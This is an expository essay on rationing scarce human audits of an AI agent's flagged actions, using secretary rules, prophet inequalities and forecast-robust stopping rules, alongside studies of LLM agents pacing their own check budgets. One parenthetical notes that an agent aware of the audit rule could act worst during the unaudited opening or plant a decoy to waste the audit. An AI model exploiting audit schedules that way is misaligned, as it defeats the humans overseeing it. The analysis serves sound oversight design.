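In 2026, several groups tested whether language-model agents can ration a limited budget for their own checks and tools. These tests did not involve human audits, so applying the results to an overseer is an inference.

Di, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Check External State?*, studied agents that hold instructions for later, such as releasing an order once its inspection status changes to "passed". The agent must use one of a limited number of checks to find out whether the status has changed. A small statistical model scores each possible check. A static policy makes every check that scores above a fixed threshold, and a paced policy adjusts the threshold to the budget and time remaining.

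Pacing had mixed results. On PM-Bench, a test of simulated weeks, the paced policy scored 0.770 and the static one 0.760 (1 is perfect) with a cap of 42 checks, but the paced policy used about 41 checks instead of 31. With caps of 126 and 168, the two policies scored the same and pacing used more checks. On a second test, GoodAI, pacing raised accuracy from 0.946 to 0.967 with a cap of 31 checks, using almost no extra checks.

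Timing mattered more when caps were very tight. Given ten checks for a week on PM-Bench, the static policy used them all in the first third of the week. It scored 0.623, compared with 0.644 for a paced policy that Di and colleagues had tuned for small budgets. A policy they trained to imitate schedules computed with hindsight by a dynamic programme scored 0.655. With 21 checks, the three scores were 0.694, 0.716 and 0.724. But pacing with thresholds tuned for larger budgets did no better than the static policy at either cap. The gains were modest and appeared when there were far more useful checks than the budget allowed. A company with twenty audits for 1,000 flagged actions could well be in the same position.

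Wang and Xu (2026), in *AllocBench*, asked whether language models ration a budget on their own. Each model saw a stream of sixty items of eight types and could keep only three types. Keeping a type earned a point for the current item and every later item of that type. Three types were common and five were rare, and at least one rare type always appeared among the first three items. A model that waited to see a type twice before keeping it would score 43.0 points on average, compared with 34.6 for one that kept the first three types it saw.

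When the items were coloured balls, the models mostly saved their budget. Only 4% to 28% of their choices, depending on the model, were for a type they were seeing for the first time. Wang and Xu then gave the same models the same sequences as mathematical problems, where keeping a type meant writing a reusable script to solve it. In this version, 88% to 100% of choices were for a type the models were seeing for the first time, so they spent their budget almost at once.

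The change seems to come from having to write code. When models only had to declare which types of mathematical problem they wanted to keep, they chose at first sight at most a third of the time. When they had to write code, even though nobody checked whether it worked, three of the four models chose at first sight at least 85% of the time. The fourth, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 39% of the time, and reached 100% only when it had to build and run the scripts. Wang and Xu trained a smaller open model on the coloured balls and cut its first-sight choices from 74% to 6%, but it showed no clear improvement on mathematical problems.

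It is less clear how bad a mistake this was, because the models didn't know that three types were common and five rare. If all mixtures of the eight types were equally likely, waiting for a second sighting would earn 37.0 points on average, barely more than the 36.7 from choosing at first sight. The stronger evidence is that the same model behaved so differently with the same sequence and budget. Both GPT models also ran with reasoning switched off, and reasoning might have helped them.

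Other training has carried over better. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes agents whose text input showed their remaining budget at each step. After training, they also adapted to new budgets and environments. So language models can learn to ration, but AllocBench suggests a company should test this on the actual task before relying on it.

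The company can ration human audits with ordinary code instead of a language model. The code only has to store the thresholds, count the remaining audits and compare each *X* with the right threshold. Wang and Xu similarly suggest that one agent should decide when a tool is worth building and another should build it.

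## Secretary rules, which need only rankings

The thresholds in the previous section require a known distribution of audit values, which a company may not have when it puts a new agent on a new kind of work. A secretary rule requires the overseer only to rank the flagged actions seen so far, but its guarantee holds only if the actions arrive in random order. Mathematicians developed these rules to solve puzzles about hiring, and computer scientists later used them for online auctions, so applying them to audits is an inference.

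### One audit and one chance

*Who Solved the Secretary Problem?* (Ferguson, 1989) traces the problem's first appearance in print to a 1960 column in *Scientific American* and defines it by six conditions, restated here in terms of audits. The overseer has one audit. The overseer knows the number of flagged actions, *n*. Every order of arrival is equally likely. The overseer can rank the actions seen so far by audit value, without ties, and decides whether to audit using only that ranking. The overseer cannot return to an action after letting it pass. The overseer succeeds only by auditing the action with the highest audit value of all *n* (the top action).

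An overseer who audits one of three actions at random picks the top one a third of the time. In *Online Auctions and Generalized Secretary Problems*, Babaioff, Immorlica and colleagues (2008) describe a better rule, letting the first action pass and then auditing the next one that outranks it. If 1 is the top action and 3 the lowest, the six possible orders are 123, 132, 213, 231, 312 and 321. The overseer audits the top action in half of them (213, 231 and 312).

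In general, the overseer skips the first *r* actions and then audits the first one that outranks everything before it. Suppose the top action comes in position *t*, somewhere after the skipped ones. Each position has probability 1/*n*. The overseer still has the audit at that point only if the highest of the first *t* − 1 actions was among the *r* skipped ones, because otherwise the audit has already gone to an earlier action. In random order, this has probability *r*/(*t* − 1). Adding up over all positions after *r*, and writing *i* for *t* − 1, gives the chance of success:

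*P*(*r*) = (*r*/*n*) × Σ 1/*i*, for *i* from *r* to *n* − 1

For ten actions and *r* = 3, this is 0.3 × (1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/9), or 39.9%. Skipping two gives 36.6% and skipping four gives 39.8%, so skipping three is narrowly the best.

When *n* is large, the sum is close to ln(*n*/*r*). If *x* is the share of actions skipped, the chance of success is then about −*x* ln *x*. This chance peaks where its slope, −ln *x* − 1, is zero, which is at *x* = 1/*e*, or about 37%, and its value there is also 1/*e*. With 1,000 flagged actions, the overseer should skip 368 and will audit the top action 37% of the time. In another 37% of deployments, the top action is among those skipped, so no later action outranks it and the audit goes unused. In the remaining 26%, the overseer audits the highest action so far, but a higher one arrives later.

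No other rule that uses only rankings does better. *Random-Order Models* (Gupta and Singla, 2020) gives a short proof. If the *i*th action outranks all earlier ones, it is the top action of all *n* with probability *i*/*n*, which rises as the deployment goes on. The chance of succeeding by waiting cannot rise, because fewer actions remain. The overseer should therefore pass on every action up to a certain point, then audit the next one that outranks all earlier ones.

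Seeing the values as well as the ranking doesn't raise the guaranteed chance of success if the values could be anything. But Ferguson reports that Gilbert and Mosteller showed in 1966 that knowing the values' distribution raises the chance to about 58%.

The ranking must be by audit value, which is harder to get right than a ranking by suspicion. A monitor that overstates every probability by the same factor leaves this ranking unchanged. If it instead reported the square of each true probability, it would still order actions correctly by suspicion, but the audit value of the backup deletion from the first section would fall from $6,000 to $120 and that of the refund from $2,700 to $810, so the refund would now rank higher.

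### More audits for the same prize

Suppose the overseer has two audits and succeeds if either goes to the top action. Under the best policy, the overseer audits nothing until about 22% of the actions have passed (exactly *e*^(−3/2)). Between then and the 37% mark, the overseer audits only the first action that outranks everything before it. After 37%, the overseer uses any remaining audits on the next actions that outrank everything before them. The chance of success is 59.1%.

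That figure is the sum of the two starting points, 22.3% and 36.8%. Matsui and Ano (2012), in *Lower Bounds for Bruss' Odds Problem with Multiple Stoppings*, prove that the same holds for any fixed number of audits when *n* is large. Their results give roughly the following for 1,000 flagged actions:

| Audits | Actions skipped at the start | Chance of auditing the top action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 368 | 36.8% |
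| 2 | 223 | 59.1% |
| 3 | 141 | 73.2% |
| 5 | 59 | 88.3% |
| 10 | 8 | 98.4% |

An overseer with twenty audits barely needs a rule for this aim. The top action must outrank everything before it, and in a random order the *i*th action does that with probability 1/*i*. A sequence of 1,000 actions therefore contains about 7.5 such actions on average and almost never more than twenty. The overseer can audit each one, beginning with the first flagged action, and will miss the top action in fewer than one deployment in 10,000. On average, about twelve audits will be left over.

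### When second place counts

The assumption that only the top action counts gives those twelve audits no value, though they could avert a good deal of harm. With a single audit, it also makes the overseer wait too long. Suppose audit values are uniform between 0 and 1, the overseer doesn't know this, and an unspent audit goes to the last action. Skipping 368 of 1,000 actions averts 0.81 on average, because in 37% of deployments the overseer ends up auditing the last action, whatever its value. Skipping only 31 averts 0.97 on average, although the chance of auditing the top action drops to 11%.

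The 37% rule's longer wait is safer only against extreme distributions. If one action is worth far more than all the others together, averting harm is nearly the same as finding the top action. This is why, as Babaioff and colleagues explain, the rule guarantees an average of at least 1/*e* of the highest value whatever the values are, and no rule can guarantee more.

The best-known rule for maximizing the total value of several audited actions is Robert Kleinberg's, from 2005. Babaioff and colleagues describe it as a recursion. The overseer splits the stream into two halves and applies the same rule to the first half, using at most half of the audits there. In the second half, the overseer audits every action that reaches a threshold taken from the first half, until the budget runs out.

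With twenty audits for 1,000 actions, up to ten go to the first 500. The threshold for the other 500 is the tenth-highest value among the first 500. Of those ten audits, up to five go to the first 250 actions, up to two of these to the first 125, and one of these to the first 62. One audit for 62 actions is the ordinary secretary problem, so the overseer skips the first 23. This shortens the period without audits from 368 actions to 23, or about two days of the three months.

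Kleinberg proved that with *k* audits this rule loses at most a share of order 1/√*k* of the prophet's total, and that no rule can do better than that order in the worst case. His example in the previous section, with a few middling values among many high and low ones, shows why, since the number of high values still to come can vary by about √*k*.

Such a guarantee is more useful for large budgets. *The Secretary Problem with Predictions* (2023) gives it as a share of at least 1 − 5/√*k* for *k* audits. That is 90% for 2,500 audits and 50% for 100, but it falls below zero for twenty and so guarantees nothing. The actual result could still be good, since this is only a lower bound. Other rules have better guarantees for small budgets. *Knapsack Secretary Through Boosting* (2022) cites one that secures about 49% of the total with two audits.

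Babaioff and colleagues also describe a rule that secures at least 1/*e* of the total for any budget. The overseer skips the first 37% of actions and lists the twenty highest among them, then audits each later action that beats the lowest on the list, crossing off that lowest one each time. The rule is easy to follow, but on average 37% of the twenty most valuable actions arrive during the skipped period, when the overseer can't audit them.

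### The unaudited opening

For AI oversight, that skipped period is the most obvious objection to secretary rules. With one audit, the overseer lets almost five weeks of a three-month deployment go by and audits nothing, however alarming an action looks. There is a 37% chance that the top action falls in those weeks. A catch that exposes an untrustworthy agent is also worth most at the start, and this rule makes an early catch impossible. (An agent that knew the rule could do its worst during the opening, or use it to plant a decoy that no later action would outrank.)

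The objection is weaker with a larger budget, as the 23 skipped actions under Kleinberg's rule show. The opening period is useful only if the actions in it resemble later ones, so a company with one or two audits would ruin the rule if it made the opening safer by giving the agent only low-stakes work. Every action in the opening would then have a low value, and the first action of ordinary risk afterwards would outrank them all and use up the audit.

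### When the order isn't random

Deployments can drift without anyone intending it. A company may replace the model halfway through, or extend the agent's permissions as staff come to trust it, so that the most dangerous actions tend to come late. Pinsky (2021), in *The Secretary Problem with Biased Arrival Order via a Mallows Distribution*, works out what happens when arrival orders in which values tend to rise are more likely than others. Pinsky (2026), in *A Secretary for Messrs. Luce and Mallows*, extends the analysis to values that tend to fall. The formulas give these results for long deployments with one audit:

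| Likeliest time for the top action | Best share to skip | Success if the overseer skips that share | Success if the overseer still skips 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drift | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 2.7 times as likely to be last as first | 49% | 37% | 35% |
| 7.4 times as likely to be last as first | 60% | 37% | 30% |
| 148 times as likely to be last as first | 80% | 37% | 12% |
| 7.4 times as likely to be first as last | 19% | 37% | 31% |

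Mild drift does little damage even if the overseer ignores it. An overseer who knows how strong the drift is can fully compensate for it. When dangerous actions tend to come late, compensating requires a longer opening period without audits, which reaches 80% of the deployment under the strongest drift in the table. But the overseer would have to know the drift in advance, and someone who knew that much about the deployment would probably have better options than a secretary rule.

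The order doesn't have to be perfectly random. *Secretary Problems with Non-Uniform Arrival Order* (Kesselheim, Kleinberg and Niazadeh, 2015) shows that the chance of success can stay above some fixed level, however large *n* is, if any three actions have at least a certain probability of arriving in each of their six possible orders. The same condition on pairs is not enough. If a coin toss decides whether all the actions arrive in one particular order or its reverse, any two actions are equally likely to arrive in either order, but the whole stream has only two possible orders. As the possible orders become closer to equally likely, and for larger groups of actions, the chance of success approaches 1/*e* again, and Kleinberg's rule for several audits also keeps its guarantee. If the order could be anything, no rule can guarantee a much better chance than picking a position at random.

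### Using old logs instead of waiting

A company that has run similar deployments before may not need an opening period, because it can learn from its logs what a high audit value looks like. Kaplan, Naori and Raz (2019), in *Competitive Analysis with a Sample and the Secretary Problem*, analyse this idea for a single choice. They take a pool of values, reveal a random part of it as history, and let the rest arrive one at a time. If the new values arrive in random order, an overseer following their rule skips none of them once the history is about 57% as long as the new stream, or about 567 old flagged actions for 1,000 new ones. With a history at least as long as the new stream, the overseer averts on average at least 63% as much harm as the prophet.

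Logs also raise the chance of auditing the top action. In a similar model, Correa, Cristi and colleagues find in *The Secretary Problem with Independent Sampling* (2020) that this chance rises from 37% with no history towards 58% as the history becomes much longer than the new stream. Gilbert and Mosteller found the same 58% for a known distribution.

The log gives some protection even if the new actions arrive in the worst possible order. Suppose the log is as long as the new stream and the overseer audits the first new action that outranks everything in the log. About a quarter of the time, the highest value in the whole pool falls in the new stream and the second-highest falls in the log. Only one new action then outranks the log, so the overseer audits it whenever it arrives. Correa and colleagues prove that with a log this long, no rule can guarantee more than a one-in-four chance of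 auditing the top new action. For the value averted, Kaplan and colleagues put the best guarantee at about half of the prophet's. They also show that a rule guaranteeing a share *c* in the worst order can guarantee at most 1 − *c* in random order.

These results require only some randomness, or none, in the order of the new actions, but they do require the log to be a random sample from the same pool as those actions. Suppose an overseer with twenty audits sets the threshold at the twentieth-highest value in a log of 1,000 actions. If old and new actions are alike, about twenty new ones will exceed the threshold, give or take six. If the new work is riskier and actions exceed the threshold three times as often, the overseer will use up all twenty audits by the end of the first month. If the new work is safer and actions exceed the threshold a third as often, about thirteen audits will go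 unused.

A mismatch is easy to repair if the company has only changed its monitor, because it can run the new monitor over the old logs and rank everything on the same scale. That doesn't help if the agent is new, because the old logs contain the old agent's mistakes. The company could treat the logs as a forecast and correct it as new actions arrive, but that requires a different kind of rule. If the logs do match the new deployment and are long enough, the overseer can use them to estimate the whole distribution of audit values and set thresholds by dynamic programming, which usually works better than a secretary rule. Secretary rules are most useful when a company has no comparable logs, but then the overseer has to accept some period without audits.

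## Prophet inequalities, which secure a share of the best possible result

Unlike secretary rules, prophet inequalities allow flagged actions to arrive in any order. Each action can have its own distribution of audit values, but the overseer must know those distributions. This suits a company that can forecast its agent's work, such as daily refunds, a few permission changes a month and a database migration in the last week. A prophet inequality guarantees the overseer a minimum share of the prophet's expected total, whatever the distributions are.

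Probabilists proved the first of these results in the 1970s. Since 2007, computer scientists have extended them, largely to study pricing, because a seller who posts a price and sells to the first buyers willing to pay it follows a threshold policy. Applying the results to audits is an inference.

### Half of the prophet's result with one audit

Suppose the overseer has one audit for *n* flagged actions, whose values are drawn independently from known, possibly different distributions. The basic theorem is that some policy averts, on average, at least half as much harm as the prophet. The draft textbook *Prophet Inequalities* (Correa, Dütting and colleagues, 2025) traces the theorem to Ulrich Krengel and Louis Sucheston, who showed that the best possible guarantee was between a quarter and a half, and credited Ben Garling with proving that it was exactly half. In 1984, Ester Samuel-Cahn found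 a much simpler proof, using a policy with a single threshold fixed in advance.

A proof along those lines takes a few steps. For any level *t*, let the excess of an action be the amount by which its value exceeds *t*, or zero if it doesn't. This is written (*X* − *t*)⁺. As *t* rises from zero, the sum of the expected excesses falls towards zero, so at exactly one level it equals *t*:

Σ E[(*X*ᵢ − *t*)⁺] = *t*

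The overseer uses this *t* as the threshold and audits the first action worth at least that much.

The prophet audits the action with the largest value. That value is at most *t* plus the action's excess, and so at most *t* plus the sum of all the actions' excesses. That sum averages *t*, so the prophet averts at most 2*t* on average.

Let *q* be the probability that at least one action reaches the threshold. The overseer uses the audit with probability *q* and averts at least *t* each time, which contributes *qt*. The overseer also gains an action's excess if the audit is still available when that action arrives. This requires that no earlier action has reached *t*, which has probability at least 1 − *q*, the probability that no action reaches *t* at all. Because the values are independent, whether the audit is still available does not affect the size of the excess. The excesses therefore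 contribute at least (1 − *q*)*t*, and the total is at least *qt* + (1 − *q*)*t* = *t*, which is half of 2*t*.

For example, suppose auditing a permission change is worth $4,000 or $8,000 with equal probability, and auditing a later database migration is worth $20,000 with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise. The equation gives a threshold of about $5,140, so the overseer audits the permission change if it is worth $8,000 and otherwise waits for the migration. On average, the overseer averts $6,500, which is 68% of the $9,500 the prophet averts.

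Correa and colleagues show that the overseer can also secure at least half with a threshold set at half of the average highest value, at the median highest value (the level it exceeds half the time), or anywhere in between. A company with records of similar deployments could take the highest audit value from each one and use the median. The overseer doesn't need to know the order of arrival to set any of these thresholds. An overseer who does know it can use the dynamic programme, which never does worse on average than a fixed threshold and so also secures at least half.

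### Why no policy can promise more than half

Suppose the agent wants to change some customer records today, and auditing this is certain to avert $10,000 of harm. The only other flagged action will come from a migration on the last day. Auditing that has a 1% chance of averting $1 million and otherwise averts nothing. Either audit averts $10,000 on average, and tossing a coin to choose between them doesn't help. The prophet averts $1 million in one deployment out of a hundred and $10,000 in the others, an average of $19,900, so the overseer averts just over half as much as the prophet.

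Suppose the first action is worth 1 for certain, and the second is worth 1/*ε* with probability *ε* and 0 otherwise. No policy averts more than 1 on average, while the prophet averts 2 − *ε* on average. The overseer's best share therefore approaches a half as *ε* shrinks.

This guarantee applies to the average over many deployments. An overseer who audits the change to customer records averts $10,000 every time. In one deployment in a hundred, the prophet averts $1 million, and the overseer gets only 1% of that.

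A company that schedules the agent's work may be able to avoid the problem by running the migration first. The overseer then audits the migration if it turns out to be dangerous and otherwise saves the audit for the customer records, which averts the full $19,900. Choosing the order doesn't always help this much. Peng and Tang (2026), in *Order-selection Prophet Inequality (Almost) Goes I.I.D*, give a policy that secures just over 74.5% of the prophet's result when the decision-maker picks the order, and no policy can guarantee more than about 74.54%. Still, the example suggests running the jobs with the most uncertain stakes early, while the budget is intact.

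The theorem also requires the values to be independent, a serious restriction when an agent is carrying out one long plan. Suppose the plan has eleven steps and auditing the first is worth $1,000. After each step there is an even chance that the plan collapses and all later steps are harmless. Otherwise, auditing the next step is worth twice as much as auditing the one before it. However long the overseer waits, the audit averts at most $1,000 on average, while the prophet audits the last step before the collapse and averts $6,000 on average. The gap widens with more steps, and Molina, Gast and colleagues (2024), in a paper also called *Prophet Inequalities*, note that without any assumption about how values depend on each other, the comparison can become arbitrarily bad as the number of items grows.

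### What more audits add

With *k* audits, a fixed threshold *t* secures more than half of the prophet's total. *Static pricing for multi-unit prophet inequalities* (Chawla, Devanur and Lykouris, 2020) shows this by extending Samuel-Cahn's proof. The prophet averts at most *kt* plus the sum of the excesses over *t*. The overseer averts at least *t* for every audit used, plus the sum of the excesses multiplied by the chance that at least one audit is left over. Lowering the threshold uses more of the budget but makes it less likely that an audit is left over. The paper sets the threshold so that the expected share of the budget used equals that chance, and the overseer then secures at least the same share of the prophet's total.

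For the company with twenty audits, the worst case is about 79%, with the threshold set so that about sixteen flagged actions exceed it on average. Aiming for fewer than twenty leaves a margin for deployments in which more actions than usual are serious. Livanos's lecture notes, *PI Extensions and Variants*, give the same reasoning for large budgets, where random variation is small compared with *k* and the margin can be proportionally smaller.

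An earlier method, by Saeed Alaei, secures a share of

1 − 1/√(*k* + 3)

which is 50% for one audit, 72% for ten, 79% for twenty and 90% for 97. The method spreads the risk of an exhausted budget evenly over the deployment. For each flagged action, the overseer works out how often the prophet would audit it. If the answer is 5%, the action is eligible when its value is in the top 5% of its own distribution. Eligible actions are worth at least as much on average as the ones the prophet audits, and at most *k* of them arrive on average. If the overseer audits each eligible action with probability *γ*, the total is therefore at least a share *γ* of the prophet's.

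Sometimes more than *k* eligible actions arrive, so the overseer can't always audit them all. Suppose there is one audit for two actions, each eligible half the time. An overseer who always audits the first action if it is eligible will have no audit for the second in half of deployments. The better policy is to audit an eligible first action only two-thirds of the time. This uses the audit in a third of deployments and leaves it for the second action in the other two-thirds, so each eligible action has a two-thirds chance of an audit.

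In *Tight Guarantees for Multi-unit Prophet Inequalities and Online Stochastic Knapsack*, Jiang, Ma and Zhang (2022) derived the largest *γ* that is always achievable. This *γ* improves on Alaei's formula for every budget above one audit, reaching 74% with five audits and 79% with eight. They prove that these guarantees are the best possible against a benchmark slightly stronger than the prophet, because the benchmark has to keep to its budget only on average. Slightly better guarantees may be possible against the prophet itself, but with two audits no policy can guarantee more than 62.7%, and theirs guarantees 61.5%.

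Their method does modestly better than a fixed threshold because it accounts for how much budget is left. *Tightness without Counterexamples* (Jiang, Ma and Zhang, 2022) proves that Chawla and colleagues' guarantee is the best any fixed threshold can offer, whatever the budget. As the budget *k* grows, that guarantee's shortfall shrinks in proportion to √(log *k*/*k*), while adaptive policies can achieve a shortfall proportional to 1/√*k*.

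### When all the actions come from the same distribution

These guarantees must hold even when the most dangerous action comes last. If every flagged action's value is drawn from the same distribution, late actions are no more dangerous on average than early ones. The overseer can then aim to use all twenty audits by setting the threshold at the top 2% of values.

The guarantee follows from counting the audits used. On average, twenty of the 1,000 actions exceed the threshold, but the number varies, and in deployments with fewer than twenty some audits go unused. The average number unused is about 1.8, so the overseer makes about 18.2 audits, each worth as much on average as a typical action in the top 2%. Over many deployments the prophet also audits 2% of all actions, and no other 2% could be worth more. The overseer therefore secures at least 18.2/20, or 91%, of the prophet's total. For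 *k* audits and a long stream, the formula is

1 − *e*⁻ᵏ*k*ᵏ/*k*!

which gives 63% for one audit and 87% for ten.

*Tight Guarantees for Static Threshold Policies in the Prophet Secretary Problem* (Arnosti and Ma, 2021) proves that the same guarantee holds when the distributions differ but the actions arrive in random order. With a fixed threshold, the company secures 91% of the best possible result if risky work is scattered at random through the three months, but only 79% if it might all come at the end. Aiming for twenty actions above the threshold is also right when the order is random, but twenty is too high a target when the risky work might all come at the end.

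No fixed threshold can do better than this formula, even when all the values come from one distribution. In an example based on Arnosti and Ma's, the overseer has one audit for 1,000 actions. Each action is worth $1,000, except for a one-in-a-million chance that it is worth $1.39 million. The prophet averts about $2,390 on average. With a threshold below $1,000, the overseer audits the first action and averts about $1,000. With a higher threshold, the overseer audits only if a $1.39 million action comes, and averts about $1,390 on average. Auditing each ordinary action with a small probability raises this to about $1,510 at most, or 63% of the prophet's result. An overseer who can change the threshold averts nearly as much as the prophet, by waiting for a $1.39 million action and auditing the last action if none has come.

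With changing thresholds and one audit, the guarantee rises to 74.5%, and no policy can guarantee more. *Competition Versus Complexity in Multiple-Selection Prophet Inequalities* (Cruz-Ossa, Perez-Salazar and Verdugo, 2026) lists the best known upper limits for up to five audits, shown in the last column below.

| Audits | Fixed threshold, any distributions and order | Changing thresholds, any distributions and order | Fixed threshold, same distribution | Changing thresholds, same distribution |
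|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 63% | 74.5% |
| 2 | 59% | 61% | 73% | at most 84% |
| 3 | 63% | 67% | 78% | at most 87% |
| 5 | 68% | 74% | 82% | at most 91% |

The 74.5% comes from extreme distributions, in which the highest value is often far above the second-highest. Molina and colleagues show this by comparing the overseer with a less accurate prophet, who picks one of the top two values at random. Against this prophet, the guarantee rises to 96.6%. Most familiar distributions are much easier than the worst case, but the harm from an AI agent could plausibly follow a hard one, with many small mistakes and a very rare disaster.

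Kong and Murthy (2026), in *Multiunit I.I.D. Prophet Inequalities via Extreme Value Asymptotics*, calculate how well the best policy does on a fixed distribution as the stream becomes very long. Suppose an action is a quarter as likely to exceed $200,000 as $100,000, and the probability falls by the same factor with each further doubling. By their formula, the best policy then gets 80% of the prophet's total with one audit, 95% with ten and 97% with twenty. For a large budget of *k* audits, the worst shortfall is about (log *k*)/(8*k*), much smaller than the 1/√(2π*k*) for a fixed threshold.

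Changing the threshold helps only if the overseer changes it well. The simple rule sets the threshold so that the expected number of later actions above it equals the remaining budget. This rule performs badly when the distribution has a gap. Kong and Murthy find that it also does badly with a single audit, securing only about half as much as the best policy, but improves as the budget grows.

Cruz-Ossa and colleagues ask instead how many extra arrivals would make up for using a fixed threshold. With one audit, the stream has to be about 37% longer for a fixed threshold to match the guarantee of the best changing thresholds. With even 1% more arrivals, the shortfall shrinks exponentially as the budget *k* grows. A seller can use this result by advertising for more buyers, but it doesn't help an overseer, because extra suspicious actions also mean more harm that nobody audits.

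In all these results the prophet has the same small budget as the overseer, but an overseer may be able to get more audits. Molina and colleagues also consider cases where the two budgets differ. By their formula, an overseer with 25 audits and a threshold fixed at the top 2% secures at least 98% of what a prophet with 20 audits would avert. Five more mornings of an engineer's time would therefore help this company about as much as the best possible timing.

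### Different reviewers and longer audits

So far, we have assumed that any reviewer can do any audit. But a company might have security engineers, lawyers and accountants, each with their own budget, and some flagged actions could go to more than one of them. In the pricing version of this problem, each kind of reviewer has a price, and an action goes to the kind whose audit is worth the most above its price. If no audit is worth its price, nobody audits the action.

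*How Many Prices Suffice?* (Huang, 2026) proves that with one fixed price for each kind of reviewer, the guarantee is exactly half, however large the budgets are. With two prices, it rises to 9/13 (about 69%) when budgets are large. The company charges a lower price for the first part of each reviewer's time and a higher one for the rest, to keep some time free for the most valuable audits. If each price depends only on how much of that reviewer's time is left, no schedule can guarantee more than about 83%. Prices that also depend on the other reviewers' remaining time can approach 100%.

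Huang's worst case for fixed prices requires the number of reviewer types to grow exponentially with each type's budget. A company with only three teams can set one fixed price per team and still approach the prophet's total as the budgets grow.

When audits take different amounts of time, mathematicians call the problem the knapsack version, because the overseer has to fit items of different sizes into a limited space. If the overseer learns each flagged action's audit value and audit time when it arrives, Jiang and colleagues prove a guarantee of 1/(3 + *e*⁻²), or about 32%, which is the best possible against their stronger benchmark. The guarantee rises to about 36% if audit value is proportional to time.

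The guarantee is this low because one very valuable audit might need the whole budget, so the policy has to keep a reasonable chance that none of it has been spent. Once the overseer has spent some of it, that audit is no longer possible, and the overseer should be more willing to spend the rest. If all audits use the same amount of the budget, the overseer should instead be most willing to audit when most of the budget is left.

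The company can improve the guarantee by limiting how long any one audit takes. Jiang and colleagues cite a result by Alaei and others that secures 1 − 1/√*k* of the prophet's total if no audit takes more than 1/*k* of the budget. It holds even if the overseer learns how long an audit takes only after choosing it. With a budget of twenty mornings, the guarantee is 78% if no audit takes more than one morning, but 50% if some could take five. The company can also let reviewers do part of an audit for a proportional part of its value. *Single-Sample Prophet Inequalities* (2026) shows that the overseer can then secure half of the prophet's total after seeing only one past example of each action.

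### The harm that gets through

A guaranteed share of the prophet's total doesn't rule out a disaster, and we can infer little from it about how much harm remains. In the example of the customer records and the migration, the two audits together would avert $20,000 of harm on average. The prophet averts all but $100 of this. The overseer averts half and lets $10,000 through, a hundred times as much as the prophet. This multiple would be higher if the migration's danger were rarer and proportionally larger.

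Theorists study this as a problem of minimizing cost, in which a decision-maker sees costs one at a time, must accept one, and wants the smallest. With two actions and one audit, this is the same as the overseer's problem, because the unaudited action is the cost. *Competition Complexity of Min-Prophet Inequalities* (2026) uses a similar pair of values to prove that no policy can guarantee a cost within any fixed multiple of the prophet's. Giving the decision-maker several independent copies of each value doesn't help if they arrive in the worst order. *Prophet Secretary* (Esfandiari, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2015) shows that even when all the costs come from one distribution, the multiple can grow exponentially with the number of costs.

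This matters more when the budget is enough to avert most of the harm. Suppose that auditing every flagged action would avert $1 million of harm, and that a prophet with twenty audits would avert $990,000 of it. An overseer who averts 79% as much as the prophet lets about $218,000 through, compared with the prophet's $10,000. If the prophet could avert only $100,000, the overseer would let $921,000 through and the prophet $900,000.

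## Wrong forecasts and deployments of unknown length

The guarantees in the previous section require the overseer to know how audit values are distributed and how many flagged actions will arrive. In practice, a company has only forecasts of both. Its old logs may come from a different agent, and managers extend or withdraw a deployment depending on how well it goes.

### Consistency and robustness

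A policy that relies on a forecast has two competitive ratios. Consistency is the share of the prophet's expected result that the policy achieves if the forecast is right, and robustness is the share it achieves however wrong the forecast is. Suppose the overseer can audit one of 1,000 flagged actions, whose values are drawn independently from the same distribution.

The best policy for a known distribution has a consistency of 74.5%, but its robustness is zero. If the forecast is far too low, every action exceeds the threshold and the overseer audits the first one. If it is far too high, no action exceeds the threshold and the overseer has to audit the last one. Either way, the choice is no better than random, and most actions may be worth almost nothing. The secretary rule ignores the forecast, so it secures 1/*e* (about 37%) in both cases.

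The overseer could toss a weighted coin to choose between these two policies. But a robustness of one-third would require using the secretary rule 91% of the time, and the consistency would then be only 40%.

### The three-phase rule

Kehne and Kesselheim (2025), in *Prophet and Secretary at the Same Time*, raise that 40% to 55% by combining both ideas in a single deployment. For 1,000 actions and a robustness of one-third, their rule works as follows:

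1. The overseer lets the first 220 actions pass.
2. From action 221 to action 538, the overseer audits an action if it outranks all earlier ones and also exceeds a threshold based on the forecast. If the forecast is right, one action per deployment exceeds this threshold on average.
3. From action 539, the overseer ignores the forecast and audits the next action that outranks all earlier ones.

If the forecast is much too high, no action reaches the threshold and the overseer audits nothing in the middle phase, which amounts to a secretary rule that skips 538 actions. If the forecast is much too low, every action exceeds the threshold, which amounts to a secretary rule that skips 220. Both rules audit the top action a third of the time, according to the earlier formula of −*x* ln *x* for skipping a share *x*.

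Smaller errors do no more damage than these. If the top action is below the threshold, so is every other action, and the overseer again audits nothing before action 539. If the top action is above the threshold, the overseer audits it whenever a secretary rule that skips the first 220 actions would. The overseer therefore has at least a one-third chance of auditing the top action, whatever its value, and so averts on average at least a third as much harm as the prophet.

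If the forecast is right, the consistency is at least

*γ* + *e*^(−*x*₁) − *e*^(−*x*₂)

where *γ* is the robustness and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the shares of the deployment at which the first and middle phases end. For 1,000 actions, this gives:

| Robustness | First phase ends after | Middle phase ends after | Consistency | Consistency with a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 368 | 368 | 37% | 37% |
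| 33% | 220 | 538 | 55% | 40% |
| 30% | 168 | 613 | 60% | 44% |
| 25% | 116 | 700 | 64% | 49% |
| 20% | 79 | 772 | 66% | 54% |

Giving up the first few points of robustness is worthwhile because it raises consistency by 18 points. It also shortens the initial period without audits from about 33 days to 20. With a robustness of 20%, the rule has a higher consistency than the best fixed threshold, which achieves 63% if the forecast is right and nothing if it is wrong.

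Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Stopping with a Predicted Prior*, independently found almost the same rule, with a threshold that falls during the middle phase. They also apply it to auditing the top action. By their formula, an overseer who insists on a one-in-three chance of success if the forecast is wrong can get a 48% chance if it is right, compared with 39% from a coin toss.

### Why no rule has the best of both

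Kehne and Kesselheim prove that no rule can have both a consistency of 74.5% and a robustness of 1/*e*. They start with a distribution for which even the best policy secures only 74.5%. To get that much, the overseer must nearly always audit a sufficiently valuable action if one arrives in the first few percent of the deployment.

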